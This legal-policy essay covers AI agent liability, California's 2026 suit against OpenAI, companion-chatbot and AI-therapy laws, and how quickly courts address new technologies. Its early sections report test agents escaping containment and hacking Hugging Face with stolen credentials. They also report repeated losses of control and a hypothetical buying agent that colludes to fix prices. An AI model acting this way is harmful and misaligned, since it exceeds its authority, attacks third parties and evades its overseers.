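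A New York enforcement attorney told the conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The rule would give providers a reason to build better limits, and they can spread small losses over many users. But applying it requires someone to establish what the instructions were. PYMNTS points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. The best evidence is the shopper's conversation with the agent, so a shopper who wants her money back may have to show it to the bank.

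### Acts nobody asked for

An AI agent can pursue a legitimate goal by means its user never considered. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that is told to find the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents on the most they will all pay suppliers. This would be illegal price-fixing if the buyers' managers had made the agreement themselves, but each manager asked only for a low price.

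In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

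A claimant can try to base liability for an agent's act on the user's instruction, the developer's design or the deployer's supervision. The *deployer* is whoever puts the agent to work, such as an employer that gives it access to company accounts.

| Basis | What a claimant would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The user asked for the act, or should have foreseen it | The request may have been harmless |
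| The developer's design | Reasonable changes would have prevented the act | Developers cannot predict every action of a model |
| The deployer's supervision | The deployer gave the agent too much access or ignored warnings | Careful monitoring can miss things too |

All three depend on some person's fault, unless strict product liability applies, so if the user, the developer and the deployer all took reasonable care, the victim may get nothing. With human workers, an employer generally has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits on the job, however carefully it chose and supervised the employee. That rule does not cover a program's actions, because it requires someone to have committed a wrong and a program cannot commit one. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a partial remedy in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They would judge AI systems by objective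 standards of conduct, which require no finding about a program's intentions, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, left out safeguards during testing, and used a test environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has also admitted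 to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI set the task, built the models and ran the test, so Bonta does not have to choose among instruction, design and supervision as the basis for liability. His allegations about supervision are the strongest. A company can plausibly argue that it did not foresee a new kind of attack by one model, but that argument is harder to make after its agents have escaped repeatedly. Because OpenAI filled all three roles, the case may reveal little about an ordinary dispute, in which a separate user, developer and deployer blame one another.

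Bonta relies on California's unfair competition law and on *public nuisance*, an old doctrine about conduct that harms the community as a whole. As Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports, he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Product liability would have been an awkward fit because it normally covers goods that a company has put on the market, and these models were still in testing. (The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which describes a separate inquiry by 15 states, refers to the model as "released".)

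California's courts are fairly receptive to nuisance claims against companies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court largely upheld a judgment against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. That paint was still on the walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face is over, so Bonta has to persuade the court that OpenAI's testing remains dangerous. This may be why he emphasizes the other incidents. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and withholding details of incidents it knows about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

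OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to technical reports and stronger safeguards since July. The comparison with other labs could hurt OpenAI in court, because a problem the whole industry has identified is easier to call foreseeable. Following common practice is also not a complete defence to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

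### "The AI did it"

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend against a claim by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The legislature passed the provision as Assembly Bill 316, with a final Assembly vote of 78–0 recorded in LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, was thinking of chatbots that had coaxed children into harming themselves, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

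The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It does not itself make anyone liable, so a claimant still has to prove a case under another rule, such as California's general duty of ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault.

Those exceptions could still let companies make much of the barred argument. A company cannot tell a jury that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the agent did, and the agent's independence would be its main evidence. Judges will have to decide when evidence about foreseeability becomes the forbidden defence. The law will probably matter most against a claim like Air Canada's, that software is a separate actor for which the company is not responsible.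 The law may not apply to Bonta's suit, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and he is suing on behalf of the public.

### Denying personhood

An AI system could be liable for its own acts only if the law made it a *legal person*, something that can own property, sue and be sued, as a company can. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most advanced robots. Supporters thought a robot with its own funds or insurance could compensate victims when no human was at fault. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, partly because manufacturers might use the status to avoid liability. The Commission did not take up the idea.

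Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. The Idaho law also covers animals, objects and features of the environment, so its drafters were not mainly concerned with who pays for an agent's mistakes. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September 2026 that state representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

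These bans change little for now, because American courts already treat AI systems as tools. They prevent a judge from recognizing an AI system as a person, but they do not settle which human or company should pay, and they still leave no one clearly liable when everyone was careful. They may also be easy to avoid. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that, under existing business law, someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. The program would then control a legal person without being one itself.

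## New legal categories written by legislatures

A legislature can deny AI systems personhood without deciding how the law should classify them. It could still extend an existing definition, create a new category, forbid a particular use, or leave the question to the courts. Congress has done each of these with earlier technologies.

### Four choices

In 1910 Congress added telephone companies to the legal definition of *common carriers*, businesses such as railways that must serve everyone at reasonable rates. Congress could therefore use existing duties, but the commission in charge had experience with railways and did little about telephones. Congress moved telephone regulation to a new commission in 1934.

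Congress created the category of "video tape service provider" after a scandal over video rentals. In September 1987, a Washington newspaper published a list of films that Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. Within 14 months, a federal statute barred these providers from disclosing what their customers watched. The drafters had included the words "similar audio visual materials", and in 2012 a federal magistrate judge in California applied the statute to the streaming service Hulu.

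The Wiretap Act of 1968 made private wiretapping a crime and required the police to get a court order to wiretap. The ban was clear, but it did not cover data until 1986.

Congress left the courts to decide whether home video recording was legal. Film studios sued Sony in 1976, and members of Congress introduced bills to permit or tax home taping, but none passed. In 1984 the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that people could lawfully record a programme to watch later.

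Legislatures have now made all four choices with AI. The European Union extended its definition of a product to software, several American states created the category of "companion chatbot", and others banned AI therapy. Tennessee ordered a study of chatbot regulation instead of imposing rules, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their existing consumer protection laws. Those states are asking judges to put a chatbot in an old category, products sold by deceptive or unfair means.

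### What is a companion chatbot?

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22601*, it is an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

New York's 2025 law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, instead defines its category by design and behaviour. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The statute joins these three features with "and", so a company can arguably avoid it by removing one. California's definition is harder to avoid but vaguer, because its legislature did not define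 "social needs".

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 states with companion bot laws by September 2026, nine of which take effect in 2027. All 12 laws require companies to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. The laws differ more in how they define a companion bot than in what they require. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows that Washington's definition resembles California's without the "social needs" test, and that Oregon's resembles New York's. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader language about simulating human conversation.

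On October 28, New York went further with a second law that bans a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots used by children. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a version of the bill that matches Levy's account, drops the relationship test. It covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses".

The table applies five of these definitions to three hard cases. The results are readings of the text, since no court seems to have interpreted any of the five definitions.

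| Law | General assistant used as a friend | Game character that will discuss anything | Airline's customer-service bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | Probably covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| New York, 2025 | Probably not covered | Covered if it shows all three behaviours | Not covered |
| Washington, 2026 | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered if it builds an emotional relationship |
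| Idaho, 2026 | Covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| New York, 2026 bill | Covered | Covered | Covered if it can talk about other subjects |

Suppose the tenant is lonely after her move and starts telling ChatGPT about her day every evening. California's definition doesn't depend on the main purpose for which OpenAI sells ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong expect in *Adam's Law* (2026) that it will reach some general chatbots if they can recall past conversations and meet social needs when a user asks them to. New York's 2025 law exempts a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could rely on that exemption, but any advertisement presenting ChatGPT as warm or personal would weaken its case.

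A game might include a blacksmith character that runs on a language model and will discuss a player's parents' divorce as readily as swords. California exempts game characters only if they keep to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* has a similar exemption, but it also exempts any chatbot that is a feature of some other kind of software. Read literally, this second exemption applies to the blacksmith whatever the topic and makes the first redundant, so a court may read it narrowly. According to Engine, Georgia's law covers embedded chatbots with no exemption.

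New York's 2026 bill has no exemption for games. One of the features it bans is output suggesting that the system is a "real or fictional individual or character that is human". A blacksmith in a fantasy game who talks only about swords would seem to break that rule if he told a 15-year-old that he was a man. The drafters were presumably thinking of Character.AI, and the attorney general may never enforce the ban against such a game.

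An airline's customer service bot becomes harder to exclude from the companion category if it remembers passengers and asks about their holidays. Washington exempts a service bot only if it does not sustain a relationship and produce replies likely to stir emotion. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that a company trying to build brand loyalty could bring its bot into the companion category. New York's 2026 bill requires an exempt bot to be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", so an airline may lose the exemption if users can get its bot to write a poem.

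### Rules for children's chatbots

California kept its definition in September 2026 but replaced companies' duties to children. Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California State Senate. Companies must determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. From July 2027, companies that admit children must assess the risks of a new chatbot before release and undergo independent audits. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the company must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

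Both states also regulate AI memory. Adam's Law requires companies to turn off persistent memory by default for children. New York's bill bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that a child disclosed in an earlier session or more than 12 hours earlier. These legislators treated memory itself as the hazard because it helps a chatbot act like a friend, whereas judges deciding who may obtain a stored memory have to ask whose record it is. The New York rule would also stop a tutoring program from using what a pupil told it about their dyslexia in a previous session.

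The bill's ban on "personal opinions" and flattery will be hard to apply. Justine Gluck told the Associated Press that several categories leave unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". These categories are also open to a First Amendment challenge because they restrict what a chatbot may express, not just how its maker verifies ages or stores data.

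### Therapy without a licence

States already decide who may practise therapy, so legislatures could restrict AI therapy without creating a new legal category. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals. Nevada banned AI therapy the same year, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists five more states with restrictions.

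The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) is aimed at professionals. A therapist may not let an AI system hold a therapeutic conversation with a client unless the therapist takes part in real time, or let it write a treatment plan that the therapist has not approved. Utah chose to require disclosure instead of imposing a ban, according to Quartz (2026).

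These laws work best against an app presented as a therapist. They are much less effective against a general assistant that someone uses for therapy, because its maker can say it never offered therapy. A court could try to infer an offer from the chatbot's behavior, but it would have to distinguish treatment from ordinary sympathy.

The bans may also affect privilege. When the Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy, it relied on the patient's relationship with a licensed professional. Someone in Illinois who wants to keep her chatbot conversations out of court would now be asking a judge to protect them as therapy, which the state forbids chatbots to provide.

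### How many bills

The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, up from an estimated 86 in 2023, according to IAPP. By February 1, 2026, at least 240 new bills had appeared, and many from 2025 were still pending.

The fullest count of enacted laws comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025, 121 of them by July 1. By the same date in 2026, they had enacted 109. Dividing these totals by the number of bills would not give a reliable success rate, because the two trackers define an AI bill differently.

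Brennen's figures for companion chatbot bills are comparable with each other. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills in 2026 and had enacted 14 by July, so even on the year's most popular AI subject, at least 85% of bills had not passed by then. Republicans fully controlled eight of the enacting states and Democrats six. Tobey and colleagues have a lower total because Brennen includes "similar laws".

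### Congress

Federal bills have proposed most of the same ideas. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) explains that the bill defines a companion by the developer's intent, so a company could argue that it never intended its assistant to be one. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. This would settle by statute whether AI systems are products, which Judge Conway could answer only in part in Megan Garcia's case.

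At the end of October 2026, Levy still described Congress as "doing little" to regulate AI. Like the email privacy bills, these two will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

Congress has not overridden state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money. The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that an executive order lacks the pre-emptive force of an act of Congress. The order also listed child safety as a subject the federal government should leave to the states.

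### Europe and Britain

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design any AI system that talks to people so that users know it is a machine, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act does not define a companion chatbot, and this rule covers the assistant, the blacksmith and the airline's bot, so the three hard cases cause little trouble. But the rule does little for a teenager who already knows that her chatbot friend is software.

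The Act's heavier duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, which do not include ordinary conversation. Those duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people without consent, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That ban has applied since December 2, 2026.

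The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. If the European Commission designates it a search engine, OpenAI must assess the risks it poses to society and pay for yearly audits. Violations can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission was still considering the designation in early 2026.

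The statute defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT fits this definition when it looks something up on the web, but not when it answers from the model alone, so two answers in the same conversation could fall under different rules. The Commission could avoid this by designating the whole product as a search engine, but it would have to stretch the definition.

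Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and pornography sites. Ofcom, the regulator, confirmed in 2024 that the Act applies to chatbots that provide any of these services. It mostly doesn't apply to a chatbot that only talks to its user and doesn't search the web.

The UK Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act with social media in mind, and its definition built around sharing left a gap for harmful content that a service generates itself. The gap became obvious in January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of women and children. Ofcom investigated X, where users had posted the images, but said it could not investigate their creation in the standalone Grok app. In February the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

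### Does harm to children explain the fast laws?

The companion chatbot laws followed a few widely reported deaths of teenagers, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited such incidents in its analysis of Adam's Law. The Email Privacy Act involved no identifiable victim and has stalled for a decade despite a unanimous House vote. One possible explanation is that lawmakers act quickly when the public can see children being hurt.

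Several laws that passed quickly do not fit this pattern. The video privacy statute protected rental shops' customers after a newspaper published one judge's rental history. The bans on AI therapy apply to clients of any age. Brennen also counts at least six state laws from the first half of 2026 that restrict health insurers' use of AI, and 28 on data centres.

Harm to children does not guarantee a law. Congress heard from the same bereaved parents as the state legislatures. An earlier bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, passed the Senate 91–3 in July 2024 but expired without a vote in the House.

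Brennen suggests another explanation, that Trump's order steered states toward the subjects it had promised to exempt. Data centres were another of those subjects, and states passed many laws on them too, although no injuries to children had prompted those laws. But New York and California had passed their first chatbot laws before the order, so the order can explain only part of the later wave.

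In autumn 2025, two California bills on children and companion chatbots reached Governor Gavin Newsom. He signed SB 243, which mainly required disclosures and suicide-prevention procedures. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. Technology companies had lobbied hard against AB 1064, and Newsom said it might amount to a total ban for minors. The visible harm was the same for both bills, so it cannot explain why he signed one and vetoed the other.

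A year later Newsom signed Adam's Law, which includes provisions of AB 1064, according to the State Senate. This time OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The other cases also differ in how much opposition they faced. The Securities and Exchange Commission stood to lose its subpoenas under the Email Privacy Act, and employers and AI companies faced expensive new duties under Europe's high-risk rules. Few organizations would publicly defend nudification apps.

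Harm to children seems to determine which subjects legislators take up, but what they pass and when depends more on the cost to organized opponents. Connecticut is a partial exception, because its new law is close to the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Tobey and colleagues report that the law forbids offering minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of listed harms.

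## How fast the law has moved and how well its moves were predicted

States passed laws on companion chatbots within three years of ChatGPT's release, while Congress has left its main rules on stored email unchanged for 40 years. Neither example is enough to show the law's usual response time to a new technology, which has to be measured in the same way for several technologies, including those that courts have barely addressed.

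### Four lags

A *lag* is the time between a technology's public release and a legal event. The table measures the lag to four events: the first ruling on how to classify the technology, the first such ruling by an appeals court, the first statute written for it, and the first Supreme Court ruling. Each figure is the year of the event minus the starting year. "So far" means the event had not happened by December 2026.

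| Technology and start | First ruling | First appellate ruling | First dedicated statute | Supreme Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, 1876 | 4 (1880) | 8 (1884) | 9 (1885) | 23 (1899) |
| Email, 1983 | 10 (1993) | 11 (1994) | 3 (1986) | 43 so far |
| Cloud storage, 2008 | 6 (2014) | 8 (2016) | 10 (2018) | 18 so far |
| Social media, 2003 | 4 (2007) | 5 (2008) | 5 (2008) | 14 (2017) |
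| Phone location data, 2009 | 11 (2020) | 14 (2023) | 14 (2023) | 17 (2026) |
| AI chatbots, 2022 | 2 (2024) | 4 so far | 2 (2024) | 4 so far |
| AI agents, 2025 | 1 (2026) | 1 (2026) | 0 (2025) | 1 so far |

The telephone row starts with Bell's invention and the Edison ruling in London, the only foreign event in the table. Wisconsin's supreme court let a telephone company incorporate under the telegraph law in 1884, and Indiana capped telephone rentals the next year. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the dispute over telephone poles in Richmond in 1899.

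For email, the starting point is 1983, when the commercial service MCI Mail opened to the public. The first rulings came in *Steve Jackson Games v. United States Secret Service*, after agents seized a computer that held unread messages. The Fifth Circuit held in 1994 that taking stored email was not "interception".

The lag for cloud storage is measured from Dropbox's launch. The rulings come from Microsoft's fight against a warrant for a customer's data in Ireland. That fight ended in 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot. *Chatrie* could count as the missing Supreme Court ruling, because the location data in that case was on Google's servers. The lag would still be 18 years, but it would no longer be growing.

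MySpace opened in 2003. In the first rulings, it relied on Section 230 to defeat a suit by the family of a girl assaulted by a man she had met on the site. North Carolina barred sex offenders from social networks in 2008, and the Supreme Court struck that law down in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017).

The location row follows Google's Location History. Magistrate judges in Chicago ruled on geofence warrants in 2020, and a California appeals court and the Utah legislature dealt with them in 2023. The first ruling on chatbots is *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal judge in California treated lawyers' prompts to ChatGPT as work product. Utah required some disclosures about generative AI the same year. The agent row starts with Perplexity's Comet browser, and the statute in that row is California's ban on the defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

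These are the earliest clear examples, and a determined search might find an earlier trial ruling for several rows. The lags also depend on which rulings count. In March 2022, Kerr wrote in *The Fourth Amendment and Geofence Warrants* that he believed the trial decision in *Chatrie* was the first on geofence warrants by an "Article III" judge, meaning one with life tenure. That excludes the magistrate judges who ruled in 2020. Counting only Article III judges would lengthen the first location lag from 11 years to 13.

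### Two traps

The length of each lag depends on the start date chosen. Engineers were sending email over a research network in 1971, and counting from then, the 1986 statute took 15 years instead of three. For Google's location data, one could reasonably start in 2016, when the company received its first geofence warrant, because no court could rule on such a warrant before the police had asked for one. The Supreme Court's lag would then be 10 years instead of 17. Some lags are even negative if counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022. A 2018 California law required some automated accounts to identify themselves, and the uniform statute on "electronic agents" dates from 1999.

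The comparison changes again if we measure the law's speed by how many people were using the technology. By that measure, AI law has been extremely slow. The United States had only about 150,000 telephones when Wisconsin's court ruled in 1884, while ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

Averaging only the finished lags also understates the wait for a Supreme Court ruling, because it leaves out technologies that still have no ruling. Three technologies in the table have one, after 23, 14 and 17 years, an average of 18. But email has already gone 43 years without one, and cloud storage 18. If both got a ruling tomorrow, the average for the five older technologies would be 23 years, and every further year without a ruling would raise it.

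Adding the AI rows to that average at four years and one year would produce the opposite error, since nobody knows how long those waits will be. *Survival analysis* avoids this by counting each technology only for as long as it has been observed. Five technologies in the table have been public for at least 14 years. At 14 years one of them, social media, got its ruling, which left four-fifths still waiting. At 17 years one of the remaining four got a ruling, which leaves 4/5 × 3/4, or 60%. Cloud storage drops out of the count at 18 years, where its record ends without a ruling. At 23 years one of the last two got a ruling, which leaves 60% × 1/2, or 30%. The share still waiting first falls below half at 23 years.

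Going four years without a Supreme Court ruling is normal for a new technology. None of the five older technologies in this sample had one before its fourteenth year, though seven hand-picked technologies can't support a precise estimate.

### Whether AI is faster at every stage

The first ruling on AI took one or two years, compared with four to eleven for the other technologies in the table. The first AI statutes also came sooner, although email came close. The pattern is less clear for appellate rulings. The first on AI agents took about a year, far less than for the other technologies, but there is still none on chatbots after four years. None of the older technologies had an appellate ruling by that point either.

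The result for agents depends on a single case and its procedure. Jones Day noted that no court had applied the *Power Ventures* line of hacking law to AI agents before Amazon sued Perplexity. That suit reached an appellate ruling in nine months because a party can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately.

*Chatrie* shows the slower route. The robbery was in May 2019, and the trial judge ruled 34 months later, in March 2022. By the chronology in Brookings' *Supreme Court Weighs Constitutionality of Geofence Warrants* (2026), the appeals panel took another 28 months, the full Fourth Circuit nine more, and the Supreme Court ruled 14 months after that. The total is seven years and one month, and the warrant's validity is still undecided.

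So the first ruling and the first statute have come faster for AI, and appeals have also moved faster where someone sought an injunction. Disputes over privilege and evidence usually can't be appealed until there is a final judgment, and constitutional disputes in criminal cases face a separate obstacle.

### Why cases about searches slowed down

Orin Kerr observed in *The Slowing of Fourth Amendment Law, and Now Advisory Opinions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, April 16, 2026) that the Supreme Court had decided no case on searches and new technology for eight years. Before that, it had taken up pagers in 2010, GPS tracking in 2012, phone searches in 2014, and both the Microsoft warrant case and *Carpenter* in 2018. The justices had been telling audiences to expect many more such cases.

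The lower courts had slowed too. A research assistant counted the federal appeals courts' rulings on the merits of Fourth Amendment claims and found fewer in 2022 than in 2002 or 1982. Kerr's impression is that cases about technology declined most, but he doesn't offer a count of them.

Kerr blames the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence from an unlawful search if the police reasonably relied on existing law. The Supreme Court strengthened the exception in *Davis v. United States* (2011), a case Kerr argued and lost. When a technique is new, the police can nearly always say they had no reason to think it was illegal. A judge can then admit the evidence without deciding whether there was a search, and a defence lawyer who expects this won't file a motion to exclude it. Kerr once drafted a motion challenging a common way of preserving internet records. Lawyers only had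 to add a name and a date, but he found it almost impossible to get anyone to file it. Fewer motions mean fewer appeals, and so fewer of the disagreements between circuits that lead the Supreme Court to take a case.

*The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* (Tokson and Gentithes, 2025), a study of more than 5,500 cases, provides some evidence for this. Courts applied the exception in more than one in eight of the cases that dealt with a motion to exclude evidence, and in nearly 30% of the decisions applying it, they avoided ruling on the Fourth Amendment. That is roughly 4% of the cases with such a motion, which seems too few to explain a general slowdown. But the figure covers every kind of search, mostly familiar ones such as traffic stops. It also can't include the motions that nobody filed, which are central to Kerr's explanation.

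For AI chats, which investigators have mostly obtained from companies with warrants, this suggests a long wait for a Fourth Amendment ruling. Civil courts can't avoid ruling in the same way, because a judge must decide whether a litigant has to hand over her prompts. That is probably one reason why courts issued a string of AI rulings on privilege in 2026 but none on the Fourth Amendment.

### What lower courts did with *Carpenter*

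After the Supreme Court rules, other judges have to apply the ruling to facts it never mentioned. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, measured how they did this after *Carpenter*, the 2018 decision on phone-location records. For *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts* (2021), he read and coded all 857 federal and state judgments applying the decision up to March 31, 2021. Of these, 399 applied it substantively to a disputed search, and 217 gave a definite answer on whether a search had occurred.

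In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court mentioned several considerations without turning them into a test. Tokson recorded which ones each later court discussed and whether they were associated with a win for the defendant. Courts discussed the amount of data in 116 of the 217 decisions and how revealing it was in 93, and both were strongly associated with the result. In 61 decisions, courts considered whether the person had disclosed the data automatically or by choice, and they resolved that question against the defendant 82.6% of the time. The number of people a technique affected made practically no difference, even though the Supreme Court had stressed it.

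These associations reflect the reasons judges write down, which may not be why they ruled as they did. Tokson noticed that courts tended to discuss considerations that supported their conclusion and omit others, including some that also supported it. A judge who has decided against a defendant for another reason may add that the defendant shared his data voluntarily.

In 144 of the 399 substantive cases, or 36.1%, the court relied on the good-faith exception and never decided whether there had been a search. The share was still about 30% in 2020 and 2021, though one would expect it to have fallen quickly, because most of these cases involved location records that the police had obtained before *Carpenter*.

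Federal courts found that a search had occurred in 21.9% of their rulings and state courts in 60.6%, according to *Aftermath of Carpenter*, Perkins Coie's summary of Tokson (2022), *The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States*. Tokson reports no correlation between the outcome and the party of the president who appointed the judge. He suggests that state judges had less experience with the old third-party doctrine and were more open to the new rule. State and federal courts also hear different cases, and the percentages don't adjust for that.

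Tokson concludes that judges largely accepted *Carpenter*. Only 29 of the 217 decisions, or 13.4%, applied the older doctrine so strongly that they were arguably in tension with *Carpenter*, and that share fell over time. Burdette (2026), in *Post-Carpenter Confusion to Post-Chatrie Clarity*, counts more than 2,000 judicial citations of *Carpenter* and finds that courts could not agree on how to use it. Both accounts can be right, because judges can accept *Carpenter* and still disagree about a technique it didn't cover, as the Fourth Circuit did when it split 7–7 over Google's location data.

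These numbers can help estimate what trial judges will do with AI chats after *Chatrie*, but they need one large correction. Voluntary disclosure was the government's most reliable argument in Tokson's sample, and *Chatrie* has since weakened it. His finding about inertia, that a minority of judges kept applying the old rule for a few years, should hold up better.

### How predictable courts have been

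*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim, Martin and Quinn, 2004) describes a contest, set up in the autumn of 2002, between a statistical model and legal experts to predict Supreme Court decisions. The model used six simple facts about each case, such as which circuit it came from, what type of party had appealed, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, but no information about the legal arguments. The experts, mostly law professors, could read whatever they liked. Both had to predict before the oral argument.

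The model correctly predicted the result in 75% of the term's 68 cases, while the experts' forecasts were right 59% of the time. For the votes of individual justices, the model was right about 67% of the time and the experts about 68%. The model apparently did better on results because it better predicted the votes of the justices in the middle, who decided the close cases.

The model's score of 75% is only slightly better than it would have got by predicting reversal in every case. The Supreme Court chooses its cases, often because a majority suspects that the lower court was wrong, and in recent decades it has reversed roughly 70% of them. The experts' score is more surprising, because they would have done better by always predicting reversal.

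*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) extended the method to two centuries of cases. For each term from 1816 to 2015, the model used only information available beforehand. It correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes. Over the last century of that period, it beat a simple baseline by around five percentage points.

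The same three researchers also studied a public tournament, FantasySCOTUS, in which more than 7,000 people made over 600,000 predictions. The best way of combining them got 80.8% of cases right. That figure looks better than it otherwise would because players could change their predictions after oral argument and the researchers tried more than 275,000 ways of building a crowd. Even so, combining forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records seems to be the best method anyone has tested on this court.

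In tests so far, language models have decided cases themselves. In 2024 Adam Unikowsky, the lawyer who later argued *Chatrie* for the defendant, gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the briefs from 37 recent Supreme Court cases and asked it to decide them. It agreed with the Court in 27, or 73%, which is again close to the score for answering "reverse" every time. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, and varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported him. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did roughly the opposite. In a 2026 sequel, *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 applied the correct rule to a dispute between two states' laws every time, while judges given the same problem did so about half the time.

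The models in these experiments were asked what the law required, not what a court would do. The results suggest that a model that gets better at legal reasoning may get worse at matching judges' decisions unless it is asked to predict them. A fair test of prediction has to use cases decided after the model's training data ends, since otherwise the model may remember the answer.

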